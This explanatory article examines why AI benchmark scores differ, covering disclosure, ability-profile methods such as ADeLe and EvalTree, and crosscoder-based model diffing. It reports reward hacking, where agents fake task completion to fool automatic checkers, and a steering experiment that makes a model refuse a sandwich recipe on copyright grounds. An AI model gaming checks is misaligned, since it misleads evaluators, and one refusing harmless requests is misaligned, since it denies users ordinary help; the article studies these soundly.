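An automatic checker can test for only some signs that an agent has completed a task. Agents sometimes produce those signs without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose two agents each complete 60 of 100 tasks, and one also gets credit for five that it did not complete. That agent will score five points higher, but the gap does not reflect greater ability.

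Anthropic reviewed its training data and reports that Mythos 5.1 attempted reward hacking, and succeeded at it, less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. This kind of improvement could lower a model's benchmark score. If an older version passes 65 tasks, five of them by exploiting the checker, and a newer one properly completes 63, the newer model is better but scores two points lower.

### What disclosure, independent tests and transcripts can fix

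Publishing the test setup lets readers see which scores they can compare. ARC Prize now plans to report results with both harnesses and label them, which would have prevented the misleading comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made that comparison without a warning.

Developers also need to disclose later changes. Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five figures had changed after publication, according to TNW. Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies explain any revision. Singh and colleagues want a similar rule for the arena that would stop developers from withdrawing the results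 of private tests. They also propose a published limit on how many variants a developer can test privately, such as three at a time.

Independent tests can confirm a developer's figures or expose a difference in setup. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic's own tests gave Opus 5 52.3% and Fable 5 42.0%, and the public leaderboard gave them 51.8% and 44.5%. Both sets of tests used the same harness, Claude Code, and the differences between Anthropic's scores and the leaderboard's are within random variation.

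The results for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on an older version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, agree less well. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists scores of 90.8% for the model and 81.6% for its predecessor, 3.7 Flash. Tenten reports Google's launch figures as 89.4% and 85.8%. The first pair implies an improvement of 9.2 points and the second 3.6, although both come from Google. According to IntuitionLabs, the newer model scored only 81.3% in an outside test by Vals AI.

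On the leaderboard for DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, every model runs four times in the same harness at a stated effort level, according to Epoch AI. That removes several of these differences, but it can't correct grading mistakes. Epoch AI says the graders check what a program does and don't require a specific implementation. But Anthropic read transcripts of Fable 5.1's failed attempts and says that hidden tests written for one reference solution rejected some valid work.

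Transcripts can also show why a model failed, as when OpenAI traced Sol's low ARC-AGI-3 score to missing memory. But developers have a much stronger incentive to look for their own models' unfair failures than for their undeserved passes, and correcting only the failures would make a score too high. An outside reviewer should read samples of both passes and failures for every model in the comparison, without knowing which model produced them.

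## Explaining a gap by the abilities each question demands

Training and testing two models under the same conditions rules out several causes of a gap, but it doesn't show what the better model can do that the other can't. One way to find out is to label each question with the abilities it requires, then look at the questions that only one of the models gets right. If most of the stronger model's extra points come from questions that require long chains of arithmetic, the weaker model's developer knows what to work on, and a buyer who doesn't need arithmetic can ignore the gap.

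Many benchmarks report scores by subject, but questions on the same subject can be hard for different reasons. One law question may require only an obscure fact, while another requires only careful deduction from a rule printed in the question. Supporters of behavioural diagnosis instead sort questions by the abilities they require. This requires only the questions and the models' answers, so it also works for closed models.

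### How ADeLe rates a question

The most ambitious system of this kind is ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels). *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents its 18 rubrics, each of which describes one kind of demand at levels from 0 (none) to 5 and above, with three example questions per level. Eleven of the rubrics cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and working out what other people believe, and five cover branches of knowledge.

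The other two scales measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to finish it. Unusualness and length make a question harder without requiring more ability. For example, ten easy sums marked as a single question are harder than one easy sum because there are more chances to make a mistake. A separate number gives the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

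A question can be high on one scale and low on another. In the Sally-Anne test from psychology, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question may be level 4 for modelling other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, because people would have taken far too long. This produced 289,944 ratings. Five people also rated a sample of the questions and settled on a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 means perfect agreement and researchers usually regard 0.7 as good.

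### From answers to an ability profile

To measure one ability, Zhou and colleagues need questions on which that ability is likely to decide whether the model answers correctly. Few questions demand only one ability, so they choose questions on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured. For example, they accept a question at level 4 of natural-science knowledge if none of its other demands is above 4. They then calculate the model's share of correct answers at each level and fit an S-shaped curve that falls as the demand rises. The model's ability is roughly the level at which the curve crosses 50%. They repeat this for all 18 scales to get the model's ability profile.

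Llama 3.1 405B, for example, correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 questions selected for natural-science knowledge, and its ability on that scale was 4.3. Adding 500 copies of every level-5 question would lower its average score to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same.

An ADeLe profile uses only one model's answers, unlike the Epoch Capabilities Index, which depends on the scores of many models. Adding a model to the study therefore leaves the existing profiles unchanged.

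Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models, including six from OpenAI, five Llama models and four smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The main advantage of larger models was greater knowledge. Reasoning models did better at logic and mathematics, at picking out relevant information and, more surprisingly, at modelling other minds. The last result comes from only about 300 questions.

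### Two profiles behind a three-point gap

Suppose a benchmark has 60 questions that mainly require knowledge and 40 that mainly require reasoning, all at level 3. Model A has a knowledge ability of 5.0 and a reasoning ability of 3.2. Model B has 4.0 and 4.8. For an ability a and a demand d, let the chance of success be

1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

This is the formula behind Epoch AI's index with a slope of 1, applied to one ability at a time. The expected results are:

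| | Knowledge questions right | Reasoning questions right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 53 of 60 | 22 of 40 | 75% |
| Model B | 44 of 60 | 34 of 40 | 78% |

Model B leads Model A by three points because its 12-point advantage in reasoning outweighs its nine-point disadvantage in knowledge. If Model A's reasoning ability matched Model B's, Model A would lead by nine points.

Scores by subject would also show these opposite strengths, but unlike the profiles, they can't be used to predict what happens when the questions become harder or easier. If the mix of subjects stayed the same but the reasoning questions were at level 4, B's lead would grow to about six points, 71% to 65%. If they were at level 1, both models would get nearly all of them right, and A would lead by 89% to 83%.

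The supplement to a later version of the study, published in *Nature* under the same title (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), discusses OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems divided into an easy half and a hard half. One of the DeepSeek-trained models, with 14 billion parameters, scored 61.8% on the easy half and 13.3% on the hard half. Most of the easy problems demand reasoning at about level 3, whereas more of the hard ones are at level 4. The model's ability lies in this range, where its success curve is steepest, so a small rise in demand lowers its score a lot.

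The ratings can also cast doubt on a popular explanation for low scores, weak mathematical reasoning. RIMO, another olympiad benchmark, has one set of problems with numerical answers and another that requires proofs. The RIMO paper attributed lower scores on the proofs to weak mathematical reasoning. But the scores could also be lower because the proofs demand more reading comprehension, more monitoring of one's own thinking and much more written expression, or because the two sets are graded differently.

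### Predicting success on new tasks

To test whether demand ratings can predict a model's answers to new questions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model. Each predictor was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It used only a question's 18 demand levels and guessing number to estimate the chance that the model would answer correctly.

They measured the predictor's performance by AUROC, the chance that it gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The averages below cover all 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. "Familiar tasks" means new questions from tasks that the predictor had trained on.

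| What the predictor received | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 demands and guessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Only unusualness, length and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One overall difficulty rating from GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The full set of ratings clearly did best. A Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the questions matched it on familiar tasks but did worse on new ones, scoring 0.79. Fine-tuning it took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, while training the random forest took four seconds on a laptop chip. A formula like the one in the example, extended to cover all 18 abilities and the chance of guessing, reached 0.76 without any trained predictor.

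Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the *Nature* version, reports about 88% prediction accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not the percentage of predictions that were right. On new tasks, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.85.

The fall to 0.75 on new benchmarks matters more, because a buyer's own work will probably resemble a new benchmark more than a familiar one. Reasoning models accounted for most of the decline, and the leading models are now reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to gaps in the mix of demands and a shortage of very hard questions. Both problems seem fixable, but nobody can know how much the predictions would improve until someone adds the missing questions.

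### How EvalTree finds weak branches

ADeLe's 18 scales were chosen in advance, so a model's weakness in trigonometry, for example, would be hidden within broader ratings for reasoning and mathematical knowledge. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives its categories from the benchmark itself. A language model writes a short description of the skill each question requires. Software converts the descriptions into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, then groups them. It splits each group into smaller groups until it reaches single questions. The language model then names every group by summarising the smaller groups inside it.

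EvalTree next looks for branches on which a model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a branch only if all the sizeable branches directly under it are weak too. If a model is good at basic arithmetic but bad at abstract algebra, the search continues past "algebra" and reports "abstract algebra". On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those about analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

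The same tree can help explain a gap between two models if it shows, at each branch, how often judges prefer one model's answers. Zeng and colleagues used it this way to compare Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on 10,000 real user requests.

They also tested whether knowing the weaknesses helps a developer. They had a language model write new training problems for Llama 3.1 8B, aimed either at the weak branches or at mathematical ability in general. With the same amount of data, the targeted problems improved accuracy on MATH by 2.5 times as much as the general ones. The targeted problems also did better than problems aimed at weaknesses found by two other methods, and slightly better than questions taken from the benchmark itself. All the generated problems drew on sample questions from MATH, so familiarity with the test is unlikely to explain the difference.

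This is good evidence that the branches identify something worth training, but weaker evidence that the training fixed the weaknesses. The experiment measured accuracy on the whole test, so some of the gain may have come from branches that were never weak. A stricter test would train one copy of the model on problems from a weak branch and another on the same number of problems from other branches, then test both on new questions from the weak branch. If only the first copy improved, the label would have identified a specific deficit.

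One apparent weakness reflected voters' preferences rather than the models' abilities. On a branch of Chatbot Arena requests that EvalTree described as ethical and inclusive communication, two much weaker models, Zephyr 7B and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Zeng and colleagues read the requests and found that many asked for toxic content. Voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. Someone relying on the branch's name would have tried to fix a skill that GPT-4 already had.

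### Differences that matching averages hide

ADeLe and EvalTree both need questions that someone can mark or judge. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) instead compares models on ordinary text, by checking how much probability each model gives to the word that actually comes next. Perplexity, the usual summary of these probabilities, is lower when a model predicts better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

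BehaviorBox searches for the kinds of context in which one model predicts better than the other. Tjuatja and Neubig used about 80 million words of web pages, books, code, encyclopaedia articles and academic papers. They used a third model, Longformer, to represent each word's meaning in context as 768 numbers, and combined these with the probabilities that the two compared models gave the word.

They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each list of numbers as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 3,000. They gave extra weight to the two probabilities, which might otherwise have had little effect among so many other numbers. For each feature, they collected up to 50 words on which it was strongest. They kept the feature if the models' probabilities for those words typically differed by more than 0.1 or by a factor of more than about 2.7. Claude 3.5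 Sonnet described what the words had in common, and the researchers corrected or discarded bad descriptions.

They compared Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of two sizes, along with versions that had received further training for chat:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.86 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.80 |
| Llama 2 13B | 8.77 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 8.76 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 13.91 |
| OLMo 2 7B, further trained | 12.76 |

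The Llama and OLMo models of the same size have almost the same perplexity, yet these pairs produced the most features. Llama was better at predicting quotation marks and runs of tabs, while OLMo was better at predicting commas, semicolons and the web code in reference sections. These advantages largely cancel out in the average. Larger models were better at old-fashioned spelling and dialect.

The chat version of Llama 2 7B had much worse perplexity than the base model but was better on 17 of the 26 features that separated them. Many of these involved conversational phrases and common grammatical constructions, which fits what developers train chat models to do.

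Tjuatja and Neubig also checked whether the differences appear when the models write freely. They chose eight strings, such as tabs and "https", and predicted which of the two 13B models would use each one more. In 500 texts from each model, six of the eight predictions held at the 5% significance level. But differences such as how often a model uses tabs matter little to most leaderboard readers, and the study did not connect any feature to a benchmark score. BehaviorBox is better suited to suggesting what to investigate. For instance, a developer whose model did badly at web programming could test whether a weakness in predicting web code was the cause.

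### Whether the labels can be trusted

All three methods rely on a language model to label or describe the material, so a different model might produce a different diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues tested this by replacing GPT-4o with other models. The AUROC on new tasks was still 0.81 with ratings from DeepSeek-V3, and it was 0.76 with ratings from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Shuffling the answer options in 200 questions barely changed GPT-4o's ratings.

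These checks show that the predictions are fairly robust, but the profile could still change with the rater. Suppose one rater put every question a level higher than another did. A random forest would predict equally well from either set of ratings, since it uses only the order of the levels. But every model's ability would be one level higher under the first rater. Comparisons between models would stay the same after that shift, although they might change if a rater confused knowledge with reasoning.

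Some of the levels are also hard to interpret. According to the *Nature* supplement, a group of 10^l people should have more than a 95% chance of including at least one who can answer a question at level l. Level 4 would therefore require a group of about 10,000 people, yet most children can pass the Sally-Anne test by about age five.

Demands that usually occur together are hard to separate. If nearly every question with a high reasoning demand also requires careful self-monitoring, a model that is bad at only one will look bad at both. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their way of selecting questions depends on these correlations. Ability scores above 5 need particular caution because the scale has no upper limit, but the question ratings stop at "5 and above", and the curve depends on an assumption that success falls to zero by level 20.

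An ability profile can also miss differences in models' habits. For example, Claude Fable 5.1's unrequested changes on FrontierCode reflected a habit rather than a lack of programming skill. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) builds on ADeLe's rubrics to measure such habits as well.

Among many small groups of questions, some will show a large gap by chance. If a tree had 200 branches on which a model's true accuracy exactly equalled the threshold, EvalTree's test could flag up to about ten of them at its 5% level, although the rule about narrower branches would remove some. Zeng and colleagues do not correct for this and suggest adjusting the threshold instead. They address the problem better by testing new questions, on which accuracy in the flagged branches was generally below the threshold. The same was true when they found the branches on MATH and tested them on a different benchmark,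 CollegeMath.

Small groups of questions are especially unreliable for comparing two models. If one model gets 75% of a 20-question branch right and the other gets 50%, the 25-point gap is only about 1.7 standard errors, assuming the scores are independent.

The check on BehaviorBox is weaker than six successes out of eight suggests. The usual correction for eight tests requires a p-value below about 0.006, and only tabs, commas and "https" meet it. When Tjuatja and Neubig looked at 5,000 texts from each model, they found more support for a fourth string, the "morrow" in "to-morrow", which Llama wrote 20 times and OLMo never wrote.

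### When "weak at planning" is an explanation

If a developer says a model fails many planning questions because it is weak at planning, and those failures are the only evidence of the weakness, the explanation only renames the failures. Zhou and colleagues say their method allows "causal" explanation: a model with an ability of 2 fails a question that demands 4 because its ability is too low. But the ability score of 2 is itself a summary of which questions the model got right and wrong.

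Defenders can reply that the profile does more than rename old failures, because it also predicts results that weren't used to calculate it. GPT-4o rates the questions without knowing which models will fail them, and the ratings help predict success on new tasks. Similarly, calling a glass fragile lets us predict what will happen if someone drops it, even though it doesn't identify the flaw that makes the glass break.

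This reply is correct, but explaining a gap between two models is harder than predicting one model's successes. Hard questions tend to be hard for every model, so a predictor given only each question's difficulty could get a good AUROC for both models without identifying any difference between them. On new benchmarks, a single difficulty rating did nearly as well as all 18 demands, with an AUROC of 0.70 compared with 0.75. A more convincing test of whether profiles explain gaps would be to use two models' profiles to predict which questions on a new benchmark only one of them will get right.

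A developer can test the planning explanation more directly by giving both models a sound plan for each question that doesn't reveal any of the answer. If the gap closes, the weaker model probably failed because it lacked a good plan. If the gap remains, that model probably has trouble carrying out the steps, and more training in planning is unlikely to help.

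## Finding internal features that one model has and another lacks

Giving a weaker model a ready-made plan can show that it failed because it lacked one, but not what differs inside the model that plans better. To look for that difference, researchers compare the two models' activations, the numbers each computes internally, as they process the same text. This is called model diffing, after the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines changed between two versions of a file. Unlike benchmark designers, researchers using it don't have to choose in advance which ability to test. But they need access to the models' internals, so outsiders can use the method only on models whose weights they can download.

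### How a sparse autoencoder turns activations into features

At each layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the activation for one token is a list of 2,304 numbers. Researchers who use these methods assume that a network represents a concept, such as refusal or the French language, as a direction in activation space, a fixed pattern of raising some numbers and lowering others. They also assume that the network can represent far more than 2,304 concepts, because only a few of them occur at once. The patterns then overlap, so researchers cannot tell from any single number which concepts are present.

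A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the patterns. Its first part, the encoder, reads an activation x and calculates a strength fᵢ for each of many thousands of features. The second part, the decoder, has a direction dᵢ for each feature, called its decoder vector. It multiplies each vector by the feature's strength and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. If x̂ is the rebuilt activation, training minimises the average of

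‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, known as an L1 penalty, grows with every feature in use, so training favors using only a few features for each token. The constant λ sets the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and using few features. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vector because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every vector to compensate, without using fewer features.

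Researchers or a language model then name each feature by looking at the texts where it is strongest, as they do in BehaviorBox, which also uses a sparse autoencoder.

### One dictionary for two models

Two separately trained autoencoders would produce two dictionaries, and nobody would know which entries corresponded. In 2024, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the crosscoder as a solution in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder reads both models' activations for the same text and calculates one strength for each feature. But every feature has two decoder vectors, one for rebuilding each model's activation. For models A and B, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the loss as

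‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢ,A‖ + ‖dᵢ,B‖)

If only model B uses a concept, a nonzero decoder vector for model A would increase the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks A's vector towards zero. A feature with one long vector and one very short one therefore appears to be exclusive to the model with the long vector.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compare a base model with its chat version and express the difference in length as a relative norm:

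½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

It is 0 if only the base model has a vector, 0.5 if the two are equally long, and 1 if only the chat model has one. They count a feature as shared between 0.4 and 0.6 and as chat-only from 0.9 upwards. Two imaginary features illustrate the scale:

| Feature | Length in base model | Length in chat model | Relative norm | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
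| French text | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.53 | Shared |
| Refusing a request | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.98 | Chat-only |

### Shared features that look exclusive

Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. By relative norm, 3,176 features appeared to be chat-only, but most were also present in the base model, so the count overstates how many concepts chat training added. Many of these features were also hard to interpret. The L1 penalty used to train the crosscoder can make shared features look chat-only.

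In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a concept's vector to zero for the model where the concept is weaker. Suppose a concept's true length is 2.0 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, its strength is 1 whenever it appears, and λ is 1. The best length d for the base model's vector minimises (0.4 − d)² + d, which is smallest at zero because any positive length increases the sum. For the chat model, (2.0 − d)² + d is smallest at 1.5. The relative norm is then exactly 1, even though the base model has the concept at a fifth of the chat model's level.

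In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features. If both models represent refusal with a vector of length 1 on the same texts, a single shared feature adds a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 to the loss for each unit of feature strength. Two features, one with only a base vector and one with only a chat vector, add the same total penalty and rebuild the activations equally well. The crosscoder can therefore learn two separate features, which makes it look as if chat training removed one concept and added another.

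Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only feature and a base-only feature pointed in almost the same direction. Not all of these pairs were mistakes. In about 60% of them, the two features activated strongly on mostly different texts, so the models may represent a concept in the same way but use it in different situations.

### Latent scaling and the BatchTopK rule

Latent scaling tests whether a feature that appears to be exclusive to the chat model really is. It multiplies the feature's chat vector by the feature's strength on each token, then finds the multiplier β_base that best fits the result to the base model's activations. It finds β_chat in the same way for the chat model. The ratio β_base / β_chat should be near 0 for a feature that only the chat model has and near 1 for one that both have equally.

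In the shrinkage example, the multipliers are 0.4/1.5 and 2.0/1.5, so their ratio is 0.2, the concept's true relative strength. In the decoupling example, the ratio is 1. Minder and colleagues tell the two faults apart by fitting the feature separately to the part of the base activation that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed. A concept lost through shrinkage appears in the missed part, and a decoupled one in the reconstructed part.

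The BatchTopK rule prevents most of these mistakes during training by replacing the L1 penalty with a limit on the number of active features. If the limit averages 100 features per token and a batch contains 1,000 tokens, the crosscoder keeps the 100,000 strongest activations in the batch and sets the rest to zero. Without a penalty on long vectors, training no longer pushes useful ones toward zero. The limit also discourages splitting a concept into two features, because both count toward it.

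Minder and colleagues compared the two kinds of crosscoder on five fine-tuned models. A false exclusive here is a feature in the exclusive range whose latent-scaling ratio is above 0.6:

| Fine-tuned model | Exclusive features with L1 penalty | False | Exclusive features with BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
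| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Meditron3 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Nemotron 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 Gemma features with the highest relative norms from each crosscoder. Of these, 301 BatchTopK features had a ratio below 0.2, compared with 13 from the other crosscoder. The exclusive features also made sense to human readers. One was nearly four times as strong for a question about when the model had been scared as for one about when people are scared. Others responded to false statements by the user or to different reasons for refusing a request.

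The last two rows of the table matter most for score gaps, because developers add medical or reasoning training largely to improve models at those tasks. The BatchTopK crosscoder found no exclusive features in either model. The models may have learned to use existing concepts better instead of gaining new ones, or the crosscoder may have missed small additions. Latent scaling did find 13 features in the medical model with a ratio below 0.2, which the relative norm alone would have missed. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) proposes another crosscoder variant for this kind of narrow training.

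### How much of the behavioural difference the features capture

A list of interpretable features could leave out most of what makes two models behave differently. To measure how much the list captures, Minder and colleagues build a hybrid of the two models. They run a text through both models, take the base model's activations at the middle layer, add the difference that the crosscoder attributes to chat training, and pass the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. If the crosscoder captures everything that affects the models' predictions, the hybrid will predict the same next tokens as the chat model.

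They measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

Σ p log(p / q)

where p is the hybrid's probability for a token, q is the chat model's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The starting point is a hybrid with unaltered base activations. If that hybrid has a divergence of 0.5 and adding the features lowers it to 0.2, the features have recovered 60% of the behavioural gap.

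On 512 chats, the crosscoder's full reconstruction recovered 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over nine tokens near the start. Minder and colleagues then instead added only the part of the difference that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. Over whole responses, this error term recovered slightly more of the gap than the reconstruction did. The crosscoder's dictionary therefore missed at least as much of what distinguishes the chat model as it captured.

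The two recoveries can add up to more than 100%. For example, if the divergence grows with the square of the part of the difference that is still missing, supplying either half of the difference leaves a quarter of the divergence, a recovery of 75%.

The hybrids also give a check on BatchTopK that doesn't rely on latent scaling. Near the start of the responses, the half of BatchTopK's 3,176 features with the higher relative norms recovered 50% of the gap, and the other half recovered 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, features with higher norms did no better than the rest. About 40% of the BatchTopK chat-only features activated most strongly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Copying the chat model's activations at those markers alone recovered about as much of the gap as adding the more chat-specific half of the features.

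The same researchers then tried a simpler method, training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the chat model's activation minus the base model's at each token. Its reconstruction recovered 88% of the gap, while its error term recovered only 30%. A version with just 2,304 features still recovered 82%, so a larger dictionary does not explain the improvement over the crosscoder. The crosscoder has to reconstruct both models' full activations, which are mostly shared, whereas the difference autoencoder can use its whole dictionary for what changed.

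The difference autoencoder therefore looks like the better choice for comparing a base model with a fine-tuned version. But recovering 88% of this gap doesn't mean it explains 88% of a score gap, because the measure averages over every token in ordinary chats, while a benchmark answer may depend on a single digit. A feature that helps a model carry digits correctly could determine whether it gets many maths questions right, yet barely change the average.

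### Comparing models with different architectures

Most gaps on a leaderboard are between models from different companies. You can't subtract one such model's activations from another's because the individual numbers don't correspond, and the activations may not even be the same length. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has 2,880 numbers in each activation, while a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B has 4,096. A crosscoder can still compare such models because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each.

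Standard crosscoders tend to miss exclusive features because a shared feature can reduce the reconstruction error in both models while taking up only one place in the dictionary. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, displaces an exclusive feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model, even though the exclusive feature matters more to that model.

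This competition also distorts the exclusive features that remain. In comparisons of Anthropic's own models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated subjects. They reproduced the pattern with artificial data, but only when the dictionary was small relative to the number of concepts. Apparently, a dictionary that small has room for an exclusive feature only if the feature covers several concepts.

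*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. The relative norms did not form the three clear groups usually seen in comparisons of a base model with its fine-tuned version. The shared range contained 18,940 features, while the range exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model contained only 910. The paper suggests that the standard loss leads to overestimates of how much two very different models share.

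Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, address this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder has 131,072 features. In the main version, 5% belong only to model A, 5% only to model B, and the other 90% to both. The crosscoder reconstructs each model's activations from that model's own features and the shared ones. A feature reserved for A isn't used to reconstruct B's activations, so it no longer competes with features that help reconstruct both. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares the design to a bilingual dictionary with an extra section for words that the other language lacks, such as the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country.

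The activations being compared must also come from the same point in the same text. One model may treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken join neighbouring tokens until each piece covers the same text in both models, then compare the activations at the last token of each piece. This worked for more than 99% of a sample of 1,000 texts.

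Nobody has a list of the concepts that a real model contains, so the first test of the design used artificial activations made from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two imaginary models. The new design found a larger share of those 102 (higher recall), especially when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts. It usually also produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts labelled as exclusive, while others matched no concept at all.

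Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety auditing, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than examining a harmless one. It is less useful for explaining a score gap, because each false positive suggests a wrong cause that someone has to rule out. The reserved sections also make the relative norm useless as evidence. A feature in A's section has no vector for B by design, and each model would have the same 6,554 reserved places even if the models were identical.

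### The Llama and Qwen features

Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. The features reserved for Qwen included one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for the party's positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. The features reserved for Llama included one for American exceptionalism. A standard crosscoder trained on the same pair found only a broad, less exclusive version of the party feature.

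Steering tests whether a feature affects what a model writes by adding a multiple of the feature's decoder vector to the model's activations while it runs. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Suppressing the party feature made it give a more truthful answer, and amplifying the feature made it produce propaganda. Amplifying Llama's feature turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority. A language model judged the answers to 30 prompts for each feature, and its ratings showed a strong effect in the feature's own model and almost none in the other.

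The evidence for Llama's feature is weaker than for Qwen's, because amplifying and suppressing Qwen's feature both changed the model's behaviour, while suppressing Llama's had no notable effect. Amplifying a feature shows that it can produce a behaviour, but suppressing it is a better test of whether the model normally relies on it.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also checked exclusivity without using the crosscoder. They trained a linear map to translate activations from one model to the other, used it to translate a feature's vector, and steered each model with its own version of the vector. A judge rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus that rating. All of the political features scored 5, the maximum. This makes it less likely that the crosscoder misclassified shared features as exclusive, although a map that translates rare concepts badly would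 also produce high scores.

In a second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model, the researchers found a feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds, a difference they had not known about. Suppressing it made GPT-OSS-20B try to write out song lyrics, though it mostly invented them. Amplifying it made the model cite copyright when refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. A feature like this could affect a benchmark score, since a grader may count a refusal as a wrong answer.

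These examples are selected successes. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most features in the exclusive sections do not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. They used a language model to pick out features related to harmful content, such as censorship, bias or deception, and then investigated the promising ones by hand. That filter suits a safety audit, but explaining a gap in maths would require a different one, because this one would miss a feature for long division.

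The results also depend on the crosscoder's training run. Across five crosscoders with different random starting points or section sizes, the party feature appeared in all five and the American exceptionalism feature in four. The narrower Chinese political features appeared in only two or three, so a researcher who trained a single crosscoder could easily miss a real difference.

When a feature is correctly identified as exclusive to one model, the other model may still have the concept. Llama, for example, can discuss the Chinese Communist Party. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that no single direction in Llama corresponds to Qwen's and affects answers in the same way.

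### When a rotated feature looks new

Fine-tuning can change the direction that represents a concept without changing what the model does with it. Suppose a base model represents French text by the direction (1, 0), and after fine-tuning the direction is (0.6, 0.8). If the later layers have adjusted to match, the model may handle French exactly as before. But subtracting the old activation from the new one gives (−0.4, 0.8) whenever French appears. A difference autoencoder could learn this as a feature for French, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had taught the model the language.

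A crosscoder can avoid this mistake in principle, because one shared feature can have a different direction in each model. But Minder and colleagues acknowledge that it can't tell a concept learned during chat training from an older one that the model now uses on different texts.

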